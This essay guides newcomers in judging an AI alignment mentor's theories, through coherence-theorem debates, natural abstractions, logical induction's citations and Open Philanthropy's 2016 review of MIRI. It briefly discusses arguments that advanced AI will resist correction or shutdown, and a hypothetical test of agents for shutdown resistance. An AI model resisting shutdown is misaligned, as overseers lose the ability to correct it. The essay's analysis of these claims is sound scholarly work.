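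1. Mathematical theorems show that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless an observer can describe it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So an observer will be able to describe sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The usual example is a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The diner starts with an onion pizza and pays a penny to swap it for mushroom, another to swap that for pineapple, and a third to swap back to onion. The diner now has the original pizza and three fewer pennies. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

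People who use the argument often go on to say that such an AI will pursue goals, acquire resources and resist attempts to shut it down. The mentor in the example, who thinks capable AI systems will resist correction, may well rely on this argument.

### Shah's objection

Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that maximising expected utility doesn't imply having goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 to every other history. A robot that twitches at random maximises this kind of function perfectly, although nobody would say it was pursuing a goal. The diner also maximises utility if the diner values paying for three swaps above everything else.

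Wentworth's prediction about bacteria avoided this problem because he assigned values to substances. If he had allowed values for whole histories of the cell, a cell that ran his wasteful loop for ever would have counted as a maximiser too, and he would have predicted nothing.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. One commenter on Shah's post offered a connection based on complexity. An agent that behaves truly arbitrarily needs something like a table listing what to do after every possible history. With two possible observations at each of 300 steps, the table would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries for the last step alone, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any AI that people can build must therefore be much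 more regular. Shah agreed with the broader point. He also agreed that nobody would build an AI with a bizarre utility function, but said this followed from facts about what people build, and that coherence arguments didn't add much.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied differently, arguing that coherence arguments don't have to rule out any behaviour because they can still make some behaviour more likely. A reader answered that the main difficulty remained. If the description "maximises expected utility" fits every agent, we learn nothing about AI systems from a better argument that they will come to fit it. Somebody first has to give the description a narrower meaning.

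The newcomer lists Shah's central point as "conceded". Fernandez accepted the logic, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour. The newcomer lists Grace's reply as "reinterpreted" because she defends a claim about what is likely instead of what logically follows. Her claim may be true, but it needs evidence about how people build AI systems and what happens to those systems afterwards, which no theorem provides.

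### Thornley's objection

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts as EJT, attacked the first step in 2023. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the theorems that people cite and argued that none of them supports the claim. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, is about lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes. An agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

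- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

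This theorem doesn't involve exploitation. Other theorems on the list concern only an agent's beliefs. The Complete Class Theorem connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

The dispute is therefore about completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things because it is indifferent, in which case the smallest improvement to either one will make the agent prefer it. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

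A trader can try to exploit the gap in the agent's preferences. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar and swaps them for the album, since it has no preference between the two options. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and has lost a dollar. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this with a simple policy of never choosing anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. Because it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

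This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could force it to take the option it likes less only if B is worse than A, which rules B out, and C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is then also worse than A. An agent that had looked ahead would have seen that both later options were worse than A, and would have kept A.

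A 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. Thornley pointed out that if the argument for completeness fails, the other three fail too, because they assume completeness.

### Marking the replies to Thornley

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Thornley didn't seem to realise representation theorems and coherence theorems were different, and offered to fill in the missing step. If an agent had no preference between two goods, Yudkowsky would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. He wrote that adding this step to the Complete Class Theorem gave at least one coherence theorem, so Thornley's thesis was false.

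Yudkowsky's reply is short, funny and very confident in tone, and a reader judging by performance might well side with him. Checking the reply against the list of objections leads to a different conclusion.

| Objection | Yudkowsky's response | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| None of the cited theorems supports the first step | Combines one of them with a trading argument | Reinterpreted |
| An agent with gaps can avoid the pump by remembering what it turned down | Repeats the pump, then asks for an example of such an agent's behaviour | Ignored at first, then disputed |
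| The pump with three goods rules out cycles, but not every failure of transitivity | Returns to the Complete Class Theorem | Ignored |

Thornley had raised the second objection in his original post, so he had already addressed the move that Yudkowsky's trader makes. The trading argument in the first row isn't a theorem, because it depends on an assumption about how the agent will respond to offers.

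Yudkowsky's request for an example was reasonable, though. He compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can be described as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and he described an agent with a gap in its preferences in abstract terms. Yudkowsky wanted to know what such an agent would do. The example of the egg and the album seems to answer this. Two agents with the same preferences may respond differently to an offer to swap the album for the egg, because of what they turned down earlier. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar will refuse, while one that has only ever owned the album may accept.

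Other readers found better replies. One argued that the agent's memory makes its preferences look complete from outside, because its choices settle into a consistent order over time. Thornley called the points great and said he was still working out his view. He later replied to a similar comment that people who use coherence arguments have to say what an agent's preferences are about before they can predict anything. An agent that pays to trade through several ice-cream flavours and back to the first is making a mistake if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. Once they have said what the preferences are about, they can detect gaps in those preferences from the agent's choices.

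A second reader doubted that the policy would work among hostile agents, since a sheep can't simply turn down the option of being eaten by a clever wolf. Several readers objected to the title because they thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was obviously about some kind of coherence. Thornley answered that people may use the name however they like, but that on any reading, the first step of the argument is either false or doesn't support the conclusion. He seems to be right, though a less provocative title might have avoided some of the dispute.

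A modest version of the argument still holds. An agent that cares about outcomes and has circular preferences between them can lose resources for nothing, and designers or competitors have reasons to remove the circularity. Thornley also accepted that people who build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, could easily end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. He mainly rejected the idea that an agent that starts out differently will be forced to become one. This matters in practice because he went on to propose using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that let people shut them down. He thought MIRI had failed to find such a design because it considered only agents with complete preferences.

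Some later statements are more careful. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth (2024) began by acknowledging a lot of confusion about what coherence theorems do and don't establish, and limited himself to simple kinds of coherence in a simple setting. If the newcomer's mentor still writes that theorems prove advanced AI must maximise expected utility, the newcomer should ask which theorem. The newcomer can then check its assumptions in an afternoon and have direct grounds for accepting or rejecting the claim.

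### A critique that the theorist largely accepted

Wentworth's main research programme has also had informed critics. It concerns the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. If it is true, an AI might form roughly the same concept of a tree as people do, and developers could hope to find human concepts inside it. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan reviewed the programme in *Natural Abstractions* in 2023.

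The reviewers separated this hypothesis from a second one, the redundant information hypothesis, which gives a particular mathematical description of natural abstractions. Someone could accept that people and AI systems will share concepts and still think Wentworth has the wrong mathematics for them. The reviewers also wrote formal proofs that several of his results had lacked, which makes it hard to say they misunderstood his theory. Lang proved one theorem, and Chan proved another, the Telephone theorem, which describes what information survives a long chain of steps.

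One of the critics' objections was that several key claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth basically agreed. Relying on his intuitions from physics, he had tended to assume that the information surviving over long distances would fit into a small number of variables. He hadn't shown that this was true, and it was arguably false in general. He thought he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. A student can label this objection "conceded", and the concession is specific enough for them to know which claim to stop using.

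The reviewers also doubted that Wentworth's theoretical approach was a good way to find out whether different systems share abstractions, and they were worried by the state of the project almost two years after he announced it. This objection is about the choice of problems, where a student relies on a mentor most, so conceding a mathematical point doesn't answer it.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, lists a later paper by Wentworth and David Lorell on latent variables that remain stable across different ways of describing the world. It also lists a paper Lang co-wrote on a related theory of abstraction. A critic who keeps working in the same area presumably thinks it has some merit, which is mild evidence in the programme's favour.

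It is less clear whether the main hypothesis has kept the same meaning. In a discussion after the review, one person described it as a matter of proving things about the distribution of environments, and didn't count AI systems with different abstractions as evidence against it. This confused another person, because most posts on the subject present the hypothesis as a claim that systems will converge. That person asked what would count as strong evidence against it.

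Another researcher who had studied Wentworth's work wrote a much harsher review, praising his intuitions and ambition but calling the technical ideas oversold. The same researcher said Jenner, Lang and Chan had written the better critique. A newcomer with time for only one is better off reading theirs, because a theorist's answers to specific objections are more informative than their response to a general verdict.

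### When the mentor answers nobody

Some theorists stop replying because they think their critics keep missing the point. They may be right. Answering takes time, and a well-known theorist attracts many objections from people who haven't read the work.

Yudkowsky did answer Thornley, but Thornley's post includes earlier remarks in which Yudkowsky comes close to giving up on explanation. When people objected that a certain theorem requires infinitely many choices, he said he couldn't remember coming close to making that kind of mistake, so he didn't know how to stop others from making it. He also regretted that people insist on doing the exercises before they change their minds, when they could predict where the exercises would lead and change their minds at once. A student who did this would be taking the mentor's word for what the exercises would have taught.

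A mentor's silence after a serious critique is weak evidence that the mentor has no good answer. Suppose theorists reply to such critiques 50 per cent of the time when they have a good answer and 30 per cent of the time when they don't. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, which would lower the probability that the mentor has a good answer from 50 to 42 per cent. If the mentor never replies to anyone, silence isn't evidence either way. It is stronger evidence when the mentor regularly answers weak critics but not the strongest one.

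The newcomer can test the claim that critics miss the point by asking the mentor to explain one misunderstanding in a few sentences, then showing the explanation to the critic. If the critic withdraws the objection, the mentor was right. If the critic can point to a paragraph in the critique that already allowed for that point, the mentor probably hadn't read it closely. The excuse also doesn't fit every objection, because checking whether a theorem contains a claim attributed to it doesn't require special talent or years of exercises.

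A former student can sometimes answer critics for the mentor. If the student answers the objections one by one, the framework can be defended and the mentor is only busy or impatient. If the student, like the mentor, says that critics don't understand the framework but can't say what they are missing, a newcomer may still be unable to say it after a year. Even if the mentor is right about every critic, someone who can't or won't explain the framework to informed outsiders may be a poor teacher for a beginner.

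### When nobody has criticised the framework

A less famous mentor may have no serious critics. The lack of criticism counts in the framework's favour only if qualified people have read the work closely.

Suppose a careful reader of a flawed framework has a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw and publishing it, and that nobody publishes mistaken objections. If ten such people have read the work independently, a flawed framework has a 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, chance of escaping criticism, so the absence of critics is about 35 times as likely if the framework is sound as if it is flawed. With only one careful reader, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, and with none it is 1, so the newcomer has learnt nothing about the framework.

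The number of casual readers matters much less. Thornley found that papers and posts had repeated the claim about coherence theorems for about 15 years, and as far as he knew, nobody had published his objection before. Many capable people had read those papers, but presumably few had checked the claim against the theorems.

The lack of critics isn't evidence against the framework either. Jenner, Lang and Chan had to work out proofs before they could say exactly what was missing, and few researchers will do that for an obscure theory for little credit. Other researchers may have ignored the framework because it looked wrong, but they may equally never have heard of it.

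The newcomer can start the missing critique by choosing one argument that the mentor considers central and writing two pages on it, listing every assumption and the step that seems weakest. They can then ask a mathematician or machine learning engineer to spend an hour on that step, which is a much easier request to grant than a review of the whole framework. The mentor's response to the two pages is more informative than a polished public debate, because the newcomer knows exactly what the objection was and can judge the reply without help. A mentor who says "that step does need an extra assumption, and here is why I believe it" has conceded something to a person with no power to embarrass them. If the mentor instead recommends reading more of the essays, the newcomer can ask which passage deals with the objection and check it.

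## Finding out whether outsiders use the framework's results

Researchers elsewhere who have tried to use the framework's results in their own work may know more than the mentor or the mentor's critics. They had a reason to notice if something was wrong, and most of them don't care who wins the argument.

An outsider here is someone with no training, funding or social tie to the mentor. This excludes former students, co-authors, friends from the same workshops, and researchers paid by the same small foundation to work on the same problem. In a field as small as alignment theory, that rules out many honest and capable people. But they would probably use the framework whether or not it was good, because they learnt it from the mentor or rely on the same people for their next job, so the newcomer can't infer much from their use of it.

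### Four kinds of use

Outsiders may use the framework in many ways, from borrowing a phrase to building a product that depends on one of its results. The newcomer can rank these uses by asking what would happen to the outsider if the result were wrong.

| What the outsider does | What happens if the result is wrong |
|---|---|
| Borrows a word or phrase | Nothing |
| Cites the result in passing | Nothing, or a small correction |
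| Builds on a theorem | The outsider's own proof may fail |
| Uses a method based on the theory | Something stops working, and people can see it |

Borrowing from the work or citing it in passing shows only that the outsider has heard of it. An article that cites the mentor when it mentions AI systems resisting correction would read the same even if the mentor's theorem were false.

Building on a theorem and using a method both allow indirect calibration, which means judging a field through another field that depends on it, but they support different claims. A game theorist who uses the mentor's theorem as a step in a new proof has probably checked it, which is evidence that the mathematics is right, but not that it applies to real AI.

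Using a method also tests the applicability claim if the method can fail visibly. Suppose an engineer with no tie to the mentor uses the theorem to choose which 50 of a company's 500 AI agents need extra shutdown tests. If those 50 resist shutdown no more often than the rest, the engineer will soon find out and stop using the theorem. If the engineer is still using it a year later, the newcomer has some evidence that the theorem applies to real systems.

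Nguyen trusts aeronautical engineering as a whole because planes rarely crash, which also gives him a reason to trust the profession's licences and peer review. Several users like the engineer would give the newcomer a similar reason to take seriously what the framework's experts say about one another.

### How to read the citations

The newcomer first asks the mentor which papers contain the framework's two or three main results, so that nobody can say later that the search covered the wrong papers. Citation databases list the works that cite each paper. Preprints and conference versions often have separate lists, so the newcomer should collect both.

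Next, the newcomer removes works by collaborators and former students, who are usually identifiable from acknowledgements and personal web pages. For each remaining work, the newcomer finds the passage that cites the result and imagines deleting that passage. If nothing else in the work would have to change, the citation is a passing one, even if the authors praise the result warmly.

If 300 works cite a result, checking them all would take too long, but a random sample of 40 is enough to detect a common kind of use. If 10 per cent of the works build on the result, the chance that the sample contains none of them is less than 2 per cent. If only 1 per cent do, the chance of missing them all is about two-thirds. Because a sample can miss rare uses, the newcomer should also ask the mentor for the best example of an outsider who depends on the framework. The mentor has more reason than anyone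 to know of one, and one real example is stronger evidence than hundreds of passing citations.

### What logical induction guarantees

Logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its earlier work, is a good test case. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet had time to prove or refute.

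Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then in the logician's sense 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is. A perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, but someone who hasn't computed the digit can't be that sure.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each statement as a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner will buy or sell the share at a price equal to its probability for the statement, while a slow process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. The traders are strategies that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, which roughly means that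 the computing time doesn't grow too quickly as the days go by.

This one condition has many consequences. Suppose a program will output a single number, and the reasoner gives a 90 per cent chance to 0 and a 90 per cent chance to 1. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.80 and owes at most $1. If the reasoner kept making this mistake about one program after another, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to avoid the mistake, even for programs that nobody has run yet.

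The same reasoning applies to patterns that look random. Suppose the reasoner keeps giving a 15 per cent chance that a late digit of π is a 7, when only about one in ten of these digits is. A trader who sells 1,000 shares at 15 cents, each paying $1 if a different digit is a 7, collects $150 and pays out about $100. If there is no quick way to predict the digits, the reasoner's probability has to settle near 10 per cent.

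Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the condition and proved that the condition implies many other good properties. They also acknowledged that the algorithm wastes computing power, doesn't choose what to think about, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with only weak bounds on how long that might take. They described their account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

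Logical induction's guarantees concern the long run, which makes it seriously hard to see the theory fail. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after somebody changes its prices on any finite number of days, roughly because a trader can gain only a finite amount from those days. It could be certain of falsehoods for its first thousand years and still qualify as a logical inductor. Nobody could refute the theory by watching a machine for a week, so an engineer can't depend on it as engineers depend on physics.

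### A small count of its users

Eight later papers on logical induction or closely related problems, published between 2020 and 2026, show how the grading works. They are only a sample, so the counts, as of October 2026, can't show how widely outsiders use the theory. A full search would also have to cover the conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017).

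| Grade | Papers |
|---|---|
| Has an author with a tie to MIRI | 2 |
| Lists the result as a reference, use still to be graded | 2 |
| Explains it or compares it with something else | 4 |
| Outsider builds on a theorem | 0 |
| Outsider uses a method that could fail visibly | 0 |

The two papers with clear ties to MIRI are the most ambitious. Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, also co-wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which suggests improving the model as a way to understand how reasoners with limited computing power think. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of decision-making for agents that can't carry out every relevant computation. Such an agent must keep testing each hypothesis it can compute efficiently, and follow the ones that correctly predict high rewards.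 Demski worked at MIRI, so the newcomer has to exclude this paper too. But Oesterheld was at Carnegie Mellon University, and it is a mildly good sign that a university researcher thought the problem worth working on.

*Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (2020) and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) list *Logical Induction* as a reference. A reference doesn't show whether or how a paper uses the result, so the newcomer grades neither paper until they have found the passage that cites *Logical Induction*.

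The other four papers explain the theory or compare it with something else. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it to mathematicians as one answer to the problem of unproved statements. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021) compares it with a proposed market for mathematical proofs and quotes the warning that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use".

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) mainly explains how its subject differs from logical induction. A logical inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have predicted well so far, while this paper is about estimating a quantity from arguments about it. The paper extends 2022 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, and Christiano wrote a paper with two MIRI researchers in 2015, so a strict grader would probably count the 2024 paper as insider work.

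*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) goes into the most detail. It calls the theory the "crown jewel" of its literature, restates the algorithm formally, and explains one of its less obvious features. A simple market that pays out when somebody proves a statement would measure how likely the statement is to be provable. Logical induction also uses assignments of true and false that are consistent with what has been proved so far, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation can add up to 1 even if neither has a proof. But the paper addresses a different problem, and it treats neither problem as a special case of the other.

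None of these four papers seems to depend on the theorems being true. Some of their authors may have ties to MIRI, but checking could only remove papers, so the two zeros in the table wouldn't change.

*ARCHES* also describes a stronger kind of use. With a working predictive theory of how limited reasoners behave, researchers wouldn't need to run machine learning experiments whose results the theory already predicted. A laboratory that skipped an expensive experiment for this reason would be relying on the theory.

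### A theory with something to measure

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, is a useful contrast because people can measure its central quantity on existing networks. That quantity, the local learning coefficient (usually written λ), describes how much freedom a network's weights (its internal numbers) still have once training has lowered the loss, a measure of the network's errors.

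Suppose we let the loss rise slightly above its minimum, by an amount ε, and ask what volume of nearby weight settings stays within this limit. For small ε, and leaving out a factor that changes slowly,

volume ≈ constant × ε^λ.

Take a network with a single weight *w* whose best value is 0. If the loss is *w*², the allowed values run from −√ε to √ε, a range of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the length is twice the fourth root of ε, and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 but the second by a factor of only 10. The second loss is flatter around 0, and that network counts as simpler in the theory although both have one weight. Statisticians often penalise a model for its number of parameters. Watanabe showed that in Bayesian learning, λ replaces half that number for models such as neural networks, in which many different parameter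 settings can produce the same outputs.

Engineers don't train networks by exact Bayesian learning, so someone still has to show that the theory applies, which can be done with present networks. Mathematicians can work out λ exactly for some simple models, so a user can check an estimation method on those models before trying it on a large network. An engineer might then estimate λ throughout a training run and use sudden jumps to predict when the network's behaviour will change. The engineer would learn within days whether the predictions were right, whereas logical induction offers no comparable test.

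The newcomer would still have to look for people who rely on such measurements. If the theory's own developers measure λ on a language model, they show that it can be measured. To judge indirectly how far to trust the theory, the newcomer needs to find an independent engineer who uses λ to make decisions and would lose something if it were misleading.

### The 2016 outside review of MIRI's papers

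When a framework has no outside users, somebody can pay outsiders to read it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and did this because it had found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly because Christiano, one of the funder's technical advisers, might have worked on the older papers.

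Christiano and three other technical advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, considered how relevant the work was to AI risk. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. The funder also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student to judge the papers as research. None of these eight saw the logical induction result, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential at the time. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who worked for the funder, reviewed it after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

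The academics could answer most of the questions without having a view on AI risk. The funder asked who else was working on the problem, what the paper added, whether the argument was sound, and how hard it would be for someone else to derive the results. It also asked how much the results improved understanding of how to reason with limited time to prove things. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains their answers. Nate Soares of MIRI had estimated beforehand how likely each paper was to get a good rating.

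| Subject of the paper | What the academics thought | How hard it would be to derive | Soares's chance of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal system that can reason about proof checkers like itself | An important milestone, though untested on real software | About 20 people in the world could start at once | 10% |
| Probabilities that respect logical relations | One didn't find it particularly interesting, and the other wasn't very impressed | No estimate | 20% |
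| Predicting computations whose results arrive after ever longer delays | One found gaps in the proofs, and the other thought it added very little | A couple of weeks for an expert, or a day or two for a competent graduate student | 8% |

Several of the objections were about usefulness. One reviewer of the second paper pointed out that the running time grew double-exponentially, and that someone who had to act early couldn't tell how close the current probability was to the final one. A reviewer of the third thought it odd to assume unlimited computing power when the question comes from having too little.

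The two estimates of the third paper's difficulty differ widely. The reviewer who said a couple of weeks also thought a formally correct write-up would take a month or two, which is plausible given the gaps MIRI's own authors left. The reviewer who said a day or two may have been thinking only of the main idea.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on this agenda. It concluded more tentatively that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

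The funder had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but still gave it $500,000, partly because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work and the funder might be wrong. Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic, and the funder suggested that he might understand the problem better. He had also worked with MIRI researchers, and a newcomer can't easily tell whether that or his longer thinking explains his optimism.

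### How MIRI replied

MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable. It was more confident than the reviewers that the second and third papers were steps in the right direction because, it argued, they had led directly to logical induction. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that neither paper was very compelling alone. One respected logical relations and the other learnt statistical patterns, and MIRI found it interesting that the simple ways of doing each didn't fit together.

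Soares's forecasts were mixed. He expected reviewers to complain that the third paper ignored standard simplifications, and they did. One asked why the authors hadn't used the field's simplest algorithm, and Soares replied that a worked example in the paper was designed to show that algorithm failing. A mathematically trained newcomer can check this reply. But he also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers thought the result was incorrect, and one wrote that the result's validity couldn't be established, though the proof could probably be fixed. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. He was also too pessimistic about the first paper, which got an excellent review.

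Predicting poor reviews doesn't show that the reviewers misunderstood the work, because someone who thought the papers were poor would have made the same prediction. The reviews would have been useful evidence about the framework only if MIRI had predicted a result that good research would get and weak research wouldn't. Soares came close when he gave at least a 40 per cent chance that outside reviewers would rate a different MIRI paper as good, but that paper wasn't among those reviewed.

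On relevance, the advisers expected real AI systems to reason by rules of thumb, not by proving theorems. Soares agreed, but said that logic was only the simplest formal setting for studying reasoning under limited computing power, and that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. He traced most of the disagreement to two questions, which a logic professor could not have settled by reading the papers more carefully: how hard it is to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how far basic research can change which kind of AI people build first.

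Soares attached comments Yudkowsky had made before the reviews, in which he objected to judging the work by how hard it looked. Yudkowsky expected that the techniques eventually used in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think they could have come up with them. He saw difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. This is a fair objection to the question about graduate students, but if neither difficulty nor present usefulness counts, the theorist has to suggest another measure. Yudkowsky's was conceptual clarity, meaning that researchers come to recognize an open problem they would once have run into without noticing. The newcomer could test this by asking engineers without ties to MIRI whether one of these ideas had ever stopped them from making a particular mistake.

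In a public discussion after the grant, one sceptic thought it looked bad for MIRI that it couldn't convince someone who had spent 100 hours on its work. Soares took much of the blame. A summary that Dewey wrote halfway through had revealed many misunderstandings, and Soares said he should have asked Dewey much earlier to explain the ideas back to him. A newcomer can check for misunderstandings in the first meeting with a mentor by summarising an argument and asking what is wrong with the summary.

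In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant, $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI. It was still sceptical because of the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

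The review partly supports MIRI's claim that the earlier papers were leading to something worthwhile, but it is one reader's opinion and doesn't show that anyone used the result. It also counts for less if the funder asked many people, just as a fit with the facts counts for less when a theory can be interpreted in many ways.

A newcomer can copy the easiest part of this exercise by showing one of the mentor's papers to a professor in the nearest mathematical field and asking how long a good graduate student would need to derive the result. The professor may be able to answer in an hour. Questions about relevance to AI are better saved for people who build AI systems.

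### Why citations are a poor guide to truth

Nguyen describes Elijah Millgram's example of an academic dean, who can't judge a job candidate outside the dean's own field and has to rely on the department. Members of the department often don't judge the work directly either. They count the candidate's peer-reviewed publications, which leaves the judgment to the candidate's sub-field. A newcomer who counts a mentor's citations also leaves the judgment to the mentor's sub-field, so the count will reflect any mistake the sub-field shares.

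A small group can also produce a respectable citation count by itself. If 12 theorists each write three papers a year and always cite the framework's main theorem, it will have 180 citations after five years, even if no outsider has read it. Outsiders may cite a result to attack it, or copy the reference from another paper without checking it. A striking claim also tends to get attention whether or not it is true.

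Even when outsiders really depend on a theory, their success supports only the part they need. Navigators can work out their position from a model in which the stars circle the Earth, because the method needs only the directions in which the stars appear. Similarly, the engineer who tests 50 agents may find that the mentor's theorem picks out the right ones, perhaps because it selects the agents with the longest tasks. The engineer could compare the theorem with a simple rule based on task length. If the rule does equally well, the engineer's success is no evidence for the theory.

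Failed attempts to use a theory rarely appear in a citation list, because people who try a method for a month and give up seldom write about it. The newcomer can ask the mentor, and separately a former student, whether any outsiders have tried to use the framework and stopped. The newcomer should hear from all the outsiders they know of, both those who stopped and those who continued.

### Work that is ahead of its field

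The mentor may reply that nobody uses the framework yet because it is ahead of its time. This does happen. George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847, and Claude Shannon applied it to electrical switching circuits about 90 years later. But people remember Boole because others found a use for his algebra, and nobody has counted the formal systems from the same century that were never used.

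A lack of users is weak evidence at first and grows stronger with time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a sound framework has a 10 per cent chance each year of getting its first real outside user, and an unsound one has a 2 per cent chance. After *n* years without a user,

likelihood ratio = (0.90 ÷ 0.98)ⁿ.

Someone who started with an estimate of 50 per cent should lower it to about 44 per cent after three years without a user, 30 per cent after ten and 15 per cent after 20. If the subject is so obscure that the yearly chances are only 3 and 1 per cent, ten years without a user should lower the estimate only to 45 per cent. The mentor should therefore say early on how soon a user would probably appear if the framework were sound.

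Funders and students can reasonably lose patience before the evidence is strong, because they have other uses for their money and time. In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. But Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, after the enthusiastic review of 2017. A student who sets a similar limit should write down beforehand what would justify an extension, and whether one expert's praise would be enough.

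The mentor's own forecasts also limit how long the defence can last. Boole's algebra could wait 90 years because nothing depended on it. A mentor who expects dangerous AI in 2036, and thinks engineers would need five years to turn the theory into working methods, needs the framework to have serious users by about 2031. If the mentor still says after that date that the field isn't ready, either the forecast was wrong or the framework has arrived too late to help.

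The newcomer can also ask what keeps outsiders from using the framework's results. The 2016 paper "Logical Induction" clearly identified two obstacles to using its theory. The algorithm was far too slow, and nobody had good limits on how long its guarantees would take to apply. The newcomer can judge whether the theory is getting closer to use by checking what has happened to those obstacles in the ten years since. A mentor who can name their own framework's obstacles as clearly can also say which has shrunk since last year, and working on that one may be a good student project. If the only obstacle the mentor can name is that other researchers haven't understood the work, the newcomer should ask what the mentor has done about that, and how many people understand it now who didn't three years ago.

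## Deciding how far to rely on the mentor

The newcomer has looked at the mentor's past claims, changes of mind, outside users and replies to critics. Each has provided some weak evidence, and the newcomer still has to decide whether to accept the offer. Some organisations face this decision for dozens of mentors at once.

### How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with senior ones, has described how it chose mentors for winter 2024–25. It had room for about 80 students, but 87 prospective mentors had asked for 223 in total.

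MATS staff aren't experts in every branch of the field, so they relied on 12 advisers from research nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think-tanks and grantmaking organisations. Each adviser rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in areas the adviser knew. Advisers could also report their confidence and any conflicts of interest. The median applicant received four reviews.

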